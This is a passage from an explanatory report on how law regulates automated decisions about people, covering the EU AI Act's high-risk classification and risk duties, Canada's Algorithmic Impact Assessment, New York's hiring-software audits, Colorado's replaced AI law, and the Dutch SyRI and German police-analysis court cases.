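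Those words set a test similar to the one in the SCHUFA case, which was whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score. But the judges in that case relied on findings about how banks actually treated people with low scores. Under Article 6(3), the provider makes the assessment before it sells the system, based on the purpose it intends. A company that sells a preparatory tool in good faith may not know that an overworked official will adopt every suggestion.

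The legislature limited the exemption with a bright-line rule that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. This closes most of what would otherwise be a large gap, since almost anyone who sells a score can call it preparation for somebody else's decision. "Profiling" has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so credit scores, rankings of applicants and ratings of drivers all stay in the high-risk tier. The exemption mainly covers software that handles documents or researches legal questions without evaluating a person.

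Even the recital's example may count as profiling. A program that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading evaluates something about her performance at work, which the GDPR includes in its definition of profiling. The provider would have to argue that the program examines the grades and not the teacher.

### Who checks the provider's answer?

The provider does not need advance approval for its conclusion. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to a national authority on request. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the duties, it can fine the provider.

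The Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus would have removed the registration duty for exempted systems, but Cooley (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and kept a simplified version. The final text deletes two items from the form. According to the earlier version hosted by Springlex, these were a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk and the member states where it is available. The provider must still enter the system's intended purpose, its status, and the condition the provider relies on for the exemption.

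A researcher who looks up a recruitment tool will therefore learn that its provider considers it preparatory, but not why. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi welcomes the decision to keep the register but criticises the loss of transparency. In another comment on the deal, it argues that regulators, researchers and affected people will find it harder to assess whether providers classify their systems correctly.

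This is somewhat overstated for regulators, who can still demand the whole assessment. But they need a reason to ask for a particular file, and an implausible summary would have given them a good one. The legislature justified the change by the cost of compliance, but copying a few sentences into a form cannot cost much when the provider has to write the assessment anyway.

The Commission was supposed to reduce the uncertainty with guidelines and practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish drafts until 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not be binding even in their final form, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission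 intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guide also says authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it will need to document good reasons.

### Acceptable risk

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must also update the assessment with what it learns after the sale and take measures against the risks.

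The provider should first remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It can add controls for what remains, and it must give deployers the information they need. The residual risk then has to be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does, and for most listed uses it also carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider's other duties include data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and a design that lets people oversee the system.

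Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so a provider and an inspector could disagree about the same program. If a scoring program wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 loan applicants, half as many as loan officers did, its provider could call that risk acceptable. But if a competitor's program wrongly refuses only 120, an inspector could reply that a better design was feasible.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers the bank in Dublin but not an ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort job applications.

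The bank must describe how it will use the program and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they may suffer, how employees will oversee the program, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 sets no level of risk above which the bank must give up the program.

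Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, credits the European Parliament with the duty to assess impacts on fundamental rights, because the Commission's proposal had not properly included those rights in its risk model. He considers the Act primarily a product safety law that accepts some side effects on people in return for innovation. He says that how to identify and assess risks to rights remains the "elephant in the room".

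The AI Omnibus reduces duplicate paperwork but leaves that question open. A deployer may now copy relevant parts of its GDPR data protection impact assessment into the new assessment or refer to them, and the Commission's AI Office is to develop a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. But if a bank has never considered whom its program might wrong, copying from an old assessment will not tell it.

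### How do you measure harm to a right?

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues find that probability, severity and their combination each have several plausible meanings, so the same system can fall at different risk levels. They say the Commission has not presented a method for calculating risk in any document from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

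Probability depends on which event one counts. In the scoring program example, each application has a 2% chance of being wrongly refused. The chance of at least one wrongful refusal among 100 applications is about 87%, if the errors are independent, and at least one is practically certain over a whole day at a busy bank. All of these figures are correct, and a provider that wants to report a low one will choose the first.

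Data on harm may also be missing. Gasiola and colleagues note that someone who estimates the probability of harm only from observed frequencies will put it at zero if the data contain no harm. This gives a provider a reason to collect less data. Even an honest bank has incomplete data, because it sees which approvals were mistakes but can't tell whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Severity is even harder to assess, because many injuries to rights leave no visible trace and people experience the same interference differently. The Commission stated in its impact assessment that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes have to put a monetary value on such harm. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his data to another country.

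They suggest ranking harms instead. Most people can agree that wrongly losing one's job is worse than wrongly losing a €10 phone contract without deciding how many times worse it is. Courts already make such comparisons when they balance one right against another, and their decisions could gradually produce a ranking. However, a rank such as "third worst" cannot be meaningfully multiplied by a probability such as 2%.

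This matters for the remaining part of the definition, the combination. The most obvious method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P(E) of each possible harm E by its severity s(E) and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

On a severity scale that runs to 10,000, one program might have a 10% chance of causing a harm of 10, and another a 0.01% chance of causing a harm of 10,000. Both have an expected risk of 1, but few people would find them equally worrying. An assessor who starts by screening out harms of 1,000 or less will examine only the second program, while one who starts by screening out harms with less than a 1% chance will examine only the first.

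Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies the approach that starts with severity. With some exceptions, Article 5 bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely harm is. Annex III lists uses whose effects can be severe, and low probability matters only afterwards, when a provider invokes Article 6(3). Starting with severity also works when severity can only be ranked, because an assessor needs only to set a threshold, not multiply severity by probability.

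This persuasively explains how the legislature drew up its lists, but it helps less with Article 9, where a provider still has to decide whether 200 wrongful refusals are acceptable. The full framework also weighs the benefits of a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. A legislature may reason that way, but a provider that did so when judging residual risk could set the bank's savings against the harm to applicants. The definition of risk doesn't support that, because it mentions only probability and severity.

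They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose whichever method produces the lower classification or the lighter measures. One remedy they propose is to require estimates under several interpretations. The provider of the scoring program would then have to report both the 2% and the 87%.

Discrimination is easier to measure than most harms to rights, but measuring it requires data about the people affected. A provider needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to learn whether its program wrongly refuses more applicants of one origin than another, and the GDPR protects ethnic origin as sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council therefore added Article 4a to the Act. It lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, if other data (including synthetic data) would not be enough, and if they delete the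 sensitive data afterwards. Deployers and the providers of other AI systems may do the same under similar conditions, but this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

### What an affected person can do

The woman whose loan application the bank refused has no say in any of these assessments. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is usually the financial supervisor. Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty removes one obstacle to applying Article 22, which is that people often do not know a machine was involved.

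Article 86 then gives her a right to an explanation from the bank, as the system's deployer. The right applies if the bank based its decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, again except in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on her, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank has to explain clearly the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

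Unlike the right in Article 22, this right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. The Uber driver whom the company had interviewed lost his claim in Amsterdam because a person had been involved. Under Article 86, he could ask what the fraud software contributed to the decision, so the graded law offers people in his position more than the bright-line rule does.

However, an explanation under Article 86 may be less detailed than one under the GDPR, for which the CJEU requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A bank that bought its program can describe the program's role without knowing why it gave an applicant a low score, and Article 86 does not require the provider to tell her. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so if a refusal falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, she would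 rely on the GDPR instead.

Consumer organisations can also enforce the AI Act through representative actions, because Article 110 adds it to the laws that such actions cover. The Omnibus brought Article 110 into application on 27 July 2026. Consumer organisations could sue a lender on its customers' behalf for breaching the Act, but they probably could not sue on behalf of drivers, who are not consumers when they work.

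### Two laws at once

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special provisions such as Article 4a. A bank therefore cannot defend an unlawful automated refusal by pointing to its provider's excellent risk management. A recital of the Act also makes clear that using a system classified as high-risk may still be unlawful under other EU law.

Each law covers cases that the other leaves out. If a program applies two handwritten rules and refuses applicants without human involvement, only Article 22 applies. If an officer reconsiders each application with the help of an AI score but does not rely strongly on it, only the AI Act applies. The 600 daily refusals in Dublin fall under both laws, so the bank needs an exception under Article 22, and the bank and its provider must fulfil the AI Act's high-risk duties.

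The risk file could also help in a case about Article 22. Under the AI Omnibus, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. These bodies should include data protection authorities. If a data protection authority doubts that employees really review a program's refusals, it could ask for the instructions and for whatever the bank wrote about oversight in its Article 27 assessment.

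### What applies when

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on penalties; duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
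| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, which helps when the legal test is a vague word like "acceptable". The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

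The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use it before then.

Some people may have to wait much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Cooley explains that this rule applies by type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. If the bank in Dublin buys its program in 2027 and the provider never significantly redesigns it, the bank may never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 22 has no exception for older software.

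This exception does not cover the bans either, so they apply to old and new systems alike. A company that breaches a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, which is lower than the maximum for a breach of Article 22.

The bans are the Act's only limits on decisions about people that have been in force long enough to have any enforcement record. Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several had still not done so. The Commission concluded in its May 2026 review that it was too early to judge how the bans were working.

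## How have graded assessments worked where they are already in use?

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so they have no record yet, but some other schemes do. Canadian federal departments have had to score their automated systems since 2020, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. Colorado passed a law that resembled the AI Act but replaced it before it took effect. Judges in The Hague and Karlsruhe themselves weighed the risks of government systems, using the proportionality test.

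### Canada's 106 questions

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal government operations, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this requirement applies to about 97 institutions. The requirement covers systems built or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones if a department significantly modifies them.

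The directive has a much wider trigger than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer has the final say. A system that summarises someone's file for an officer deciding on a benefit is therefore covered. Software that applies handwritten rules is also covered if officials used their own judgement to draw up the rules, but a program that only checks an age limit laid down in a regulation is not. The main exclusions are the tax agency, the armed forces and national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can when they use national security systems.

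The assessment is a questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about protective measures, worth up to 77. The risk points form the raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the protective points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

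The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the duties at each level. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text, parts of which the Treasury Board has since amended.

| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision | Outside experts consulted | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system | None | None |
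| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system | At least one | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Only a human | At least one | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Only a human | At least two | The Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Training and public notice requirements also become stricter as the level rises. At the lowest level, a department need only publish a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

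### One point between Level III and Level II

Suppose a department wants to use a program to assess disability benefit claims, and the department's answers add up to 96 of 169 risk points, or 56.8%. That puts the program at Level III. The department has 61 of the 77 points for protective measures, or 79.2%, which is too low to earn a deduction from the risk score. The program therefore stays at Level III, and an officer must decide every claim.

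The department then consults one more group and earns another point. It now has 62 points, or 80.5%, and deducts 15% from its raw score:

96 × 0.85 = 81.6, and 81.6 ÷ 169 = 48.3%

The program is now at Level II. It may decide claims alone, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it. The same would happen to any system with a raw score between 86 and 99.

This deduction gives departments more reason to adopt safeguards, and a department needs many of them to earn 62 points. But the reward is odd, because extra consultation doesn't help a claimant whose medical history the program misreads, and the officer who might have noticed the mistake is no longer required. Safeguards also have no effect on the level below the threshold, so a department with 61 protective points gets no more credit than one with none.

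The Canadian score also gives slightly more weight to questions about the data, worth up to 55 points, than to the system's impact on people's rights, health and livelihood, worth up to 52. The type of decision adds at most 8. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type would get 60 points from them, or 35.5%. Adding the maximum for the project's general risk profile and background would bring it to only 82 points, or 48.5%, which is still Level II. A system that dangerous would presumably pick up points elsewhere, but the scoring doesn't guarantee that severe harm leads to a high level. Gasiola and colleagues recommended starting with severity for the AI Act, whereas the Canadian score adds severity to everything else.

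### What the published assessments show

Departments must publish the final results of their assessments. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes the assessment of a model that helps to organise work on employment insurance claims. The model received 30 points for risk and 29 for protective measures, which would be about 18% and 38% of the current maximums. With those percentages, there would be no deduction from the risk score and the system would be at Level I, the level the department reported. As a Level I system, it needed no peer review and no notice to claimants.

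Such documents can be useful to people outside government. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer uses them to understand the systems that influence decisions about his clients. Under Article 22 or the AI Act, he would have to make a request, have a client who had been refused, or both, to learn as much about a government system.

Canadian departments have published few assessments. By spring 2024, a group led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario had catalogued about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, while the official portal held fewer than two dozen assessments. Many of the tools may fall outside the directive because they predate April 2020, belong to the tax agency, or have nothing to do with decisions about individuals, so the gap does not show that departments ignored the directive on a large scale. Readers can't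 tell from the portal how many required assessments are missing.

It is also hard to judge how complete the published assessments are. Readers can see a department's answers, but the department only has to produce its evidence on request. The Treasury Board instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a fully completed questionnaire can hide a lot that officials did not know. This instruction makes sense for questions about protective measures, since a department should not get credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, it gives a department that never looked into a possible harm a lower score than one that looked and found it.

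Outside experts could correct some of this. The Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for projects at Levels II to IV. But the department that scores a project also commissions the review and selects the reviewers. Systems it scores at Level I get no review, so nobody outside the department checks whether those scores are too low.

No impact level in the directive requires a department to give up its system. A department that breaks the rules faces consequences from within government, under the Financial Administration Act. A person whose claim the system refused can use any existing appeal against that decision, but the directive provides no separate way to contest the score. There is no well-known case of a department withdrawing a system because it scored too high. That is weak evidence of failure, though, because departments first fill in the questionnaire at the design stage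 and do not publish the results until just before launch. A project that officials dropped after a bad first score would probably not appear on the portal.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers, and the city has enforced it, at least officially, since 5 July 2023. Employers who use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The law requires audits that measure risk but does not grade it, since an employer may keep using a tool whatever the audit finds.

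The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a published 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

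The law's weak point was its test for which software it covers. *Null Compliance* (2024), the most detailed study of the law's first months, explains that software is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources.

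Two employers might rent the same program for ranking CVs. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, so it needs an audit because the ranking outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the ranking and a single interview 50% each. The ranking counts for more than it does at the first employer, but it doesn't outweigh the interview, so the second employer can say that the law does not apply. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the employer may never have written them down.

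### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for audits and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might spend. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

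Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The researchers did not conclude that the other 95% or so were breaking the law, because the law lets employers decide whether their own software is covered. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have concluded that its software falls outside the definition, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might be withholding bad results. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether there was one to find.

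The employers' replies support this reading. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but no applicant or researcher could check, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion.

The published audits are very weak evidence about the tools New York employers actually use, because employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for leaving an audit unpublished is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the 0.8 test. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

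Audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The law did persuade some employers to avoid the software. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that did the same even though nobody was enforcing the law. It's hard to call this a success or a failure. An employer may drop a biased tool, but it may also drop a fair one to avoid paying for an audit, and go back to recruiters whose biases no law requires anyone to measure.

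### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

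The auditors also checked the department's work by looking at 32 companies. They found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

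*Null Compliance*, a Cornell study, blames the law's design, which it reads as leaving the department dependent on complaints and unable to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller criticised the department for not being more active. The 17 instances of possible non-compliance suggest that the department could have found more under the law as it stands. To establish a violation, however, an inspector would still have to show how much weight the employer gave the software, and better hotline staff would not solve that problem. The city has since promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

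### Colorado gives up risk assessment

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closer to the EU's approach than any other American state law. It applied to high-risk systems, defined as those that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. The Act would have required companies to have risk management programmes, complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

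None of this ever took effect. Lowenstein Sandler recounts that the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. So the "substantial factor" test has no case law and will not have any.

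The new law drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and offer review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people when it uses a covered system. After an adverse decision, the company must describe the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". These duties resemble the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, but the law does not include Article 22's prohibition.

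A system is now covered if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the old test, the output only had to be capable of affecting the outcome, which is much easier for an outsider to establish.

The Colorado Department of Law has tried to deal with this in its rules. Its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), from August, offered two versions of the test for material influence. Both presumed material influence in certain circumstances and let companies rebut the presumption. Byte Back (2026) judged that companies would find it easier to escape the law under the second version, and the department chose that version in October.

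Under the October draft, the department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. A company could rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that its reviewer had independently considered substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same result as the software on her own, which would happen more often with more accurate software.

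The objection is correct but leaves out that the company knows how its reviewer worked and the rejected applicant does not. That is why Germany's Bundesgerichtshof adopted a similar presumption for credit scores in the same month. If the presumption were wrong in Colorado, the company would only have to send an explanation and perhaps look at the file again, whereas under Article 22 it might have to stop the practice.

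The exemptions seem a bigger problem. The statute excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, and it covers employment only where there is or may be an employer–employee relationship. It therefore probably wouldn't cover software that suspends drivers for suspected fraud, the practice behind much of Uber's €825 million fine in the Netherlands. EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticises the number of exempt industries and notes that individuals cannot sue companies under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the Chamber's letter quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

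California's rules take effect on the same day but apply more narrowly. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if the business makes the decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A hiring tool whose recommendations a recruiter reviews in this way may therefore be covered in Colorado but exempt in California.

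### SyRI: a model the judges could not see

In the Dutch and German cases, people who might be affected by the system sued, and the judges, rather than the organisation that used it, decided how serious its risks were.

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies that wanted to use it, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood. The law allowed them to combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, benefits, debts, housing and education. An agency replaced the names with codes and compared the combined data with a risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided who would be the subject of a risk report. The people concerned were not told automatically.

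Several civil society organisations, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. They challenged the legislation behind SyRI, so they did not have to show that the system had wrongly accused anyone.

In its 2020 ruling on the right to respect for private life, the District Court of The Hague largely accepted the state's reasons for looking for benefit fraud. It agreed that such fraud is costly and undermines support for the welfare system, and that the government may use new technology to detect it. But the court held that a state that adopts new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between the technology's benefits and people's private lives.

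The court weighed the amount of data SyRI used and the secrecy around it against the system. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour, so the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it was accurate. They also could not rule out that it discriminated, which worried them because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. No one independent checked beforehand whether a given project needed all the data it combined. The court concluded that the legislation did not strike a fair balance and declared that it had no binding effect.

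The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the court had not forbidden the state to link data to look for fraud, and had said that a system with better safeguards might be lawful. Parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which critics called "Super SyRI".

### How the German court graded police analysis

The German Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in February 2023, but its answer was closer to a grading scheme. Hesse and Hamburg had authorised their police to analyse stored data automatically. Hesse's police already did so with hessenDATA, a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. It can search databases that used to be separate and show connections between people, places and events. Hamburg's police did not yet use the power.

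The court treated the analysis as a separate interference that needed its own justification under the right to decide about one's own data, even though the police already had the data lawfully. It reasoned that combining data can reveal things about a person that no single file contains, and that the results can draw in people who only witnessed an accident or reported a theft.

The court accepted that preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, and that automated analysis can help when the police have to search large amounts of data quickly. It then considered how severe the interference was, which depends on the kind and amount of data the police may include and the methods they may use. Searching a few databases for a known licence plate is a relatively mild interference, while using software to go through data on uninvolved people and predict who is dangerous is a severe one, especially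 if the software learns its own criteria.

The more severely an analysis interferes with people's rights, the stronger the reason the police need for it. For the most intrusive analysis, they need specific facts that point to a danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. If a legislature wants to let the police act on weaker grounds, it must restrict the data or the methods they can use.

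The laws in Hesse and Hamburg put hardly any limits on data or methods, and let the police use the analysis to prevent listed crimes even without a sufficiently specific danger. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision void, but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under much stricter conditions. The Hessian parliament then amended the law, and the police kept their analysis software, hessenDATA.

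This is in effect a graded assessment, and it avoids some of the difficulties with the AI Act's definition of risk. The judges ranked interferences by severity and matched each rank with a condition for using the system, without estimating how likely the software was to accuse an innocent person. The result is less precise than a Canadian score, but a police force cannot lower its system's level by consulting another stakeholder.

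### Who grades, who can object, and what changed

| Scheme | Who assesses the risk | Who can challenge the assessment | What happened to systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department that uses the system | The Treasury Board, within government | No well-known withdrawal because of a score |
| Local Law 144 | The employer decides whether the law applies; an auditor it pays measures bias | The city's enforcement department, mostly after complaints | Some employers stopped using tools in New York |
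| Colorado's 2024 act | The companies themselves | Never applied | Never applied |
| SyRI | Judges | Organisations and individuals, in court | The system ended |
| German police data | Judges | People who might be affected, in court | Hamburg lost its power; Hesse kept its platform under a narrower law |

The courts did more to stop or restrict systems than the assessment schemes did, but this comparison makes the courts look more effective than they were. People remember SyRI because the government lost, while nobody keeps a list of systems that judges never reviewed. Both courts were also slow. The rules behind SyRI dated from 2014, and Hesse's police had used hessenDATA for about five years before the judgment. Both cases concerned legislation on what the state may do, so they offer little direct help to a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software. Completing the Canadian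 questionnaire costs far less than a constitutional case, and officials must do it before launching any covered system, including those that nobody would sue over.

Much of the difference in results comes from how each scheme treats missing information. In Canada, a department that does not know the answer to a risk question gives itself the lowest score. In New York, an employer that publishes nothing usually faces no consequences, because nobody can show that it had to publish. In The Hague, the state lost its court case largely because it kept its model secret.

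An assessment scheme can adopt the same approach without involving a court in every case. Canada could give unknown risks the highest score instead of the lowest. New York could require every employer that uses screening software to register it, as the AI Act does for exempted systems, and to give reasons if it considers the software exempt. Colorado's draft presumption would also put the burden on the company, because a reviewer who agrees with the software would need some evidence that she thought about the case herself.

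## Does a human reviewer change the decision or only its legal category?

The bank that refuses 600 loan applicants a day by machine can avoid Article 22, including its exceptions and safeguards, if an employee really decides each refusal. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), in which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) announced its guidance on such reviews, confirms that these decisions fall outside the article.

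Regulators have recommended adding human involvement to avoid the ban on automated decisions. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, are still the starting point for the subject. PANELFIT, a European research project on data protection and ethics, quotes their advice that a company should not automate high-impact decisions if no exception applies, but can still use profiles if it significantly increases human intervention.

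The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave the tax administration similar advice in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). According to an official answer to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2025), software may select people for checks without a specific law, under some conditions. Officials may use the selection only to help decide whether to ask questions or collect information, and meaningful human review must come before any consequences.

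This incentive does some good if the applicant really gets a human decision. But the bank benefits from the change in legal category and pays for the review, so it has a reason to spend as little on it as a court will accept. With 38 loan officers, each refusal gets half an hour, but with three, each officer has 200 files a day and about two and a half minutes per file.

### Oversight under Article 14

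Under the AI Act, however, the bank's program is high-risk with or without a loan officer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to stop the system. Article 14 expressly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

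The same loan officer can take a bank's refusals out of Article 22 of the GDPR and provide the human oversight that the AI Act requires. But Article 22 concerns her part in each decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can control the system. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can switch the program off might satisfy Article 14, but every refusal would still be solely automated. An officer who reads every file carefully but has the same biases as the program takes the refusals out of Article 22 without making them fairer.

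Article 14 of the EU AI Act has one bright-line rule about reviewers. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for some police, border and asylum uses. For other systems, the article does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of oversight and the overseers' place within an organisation.

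### What makes a review meaningful?

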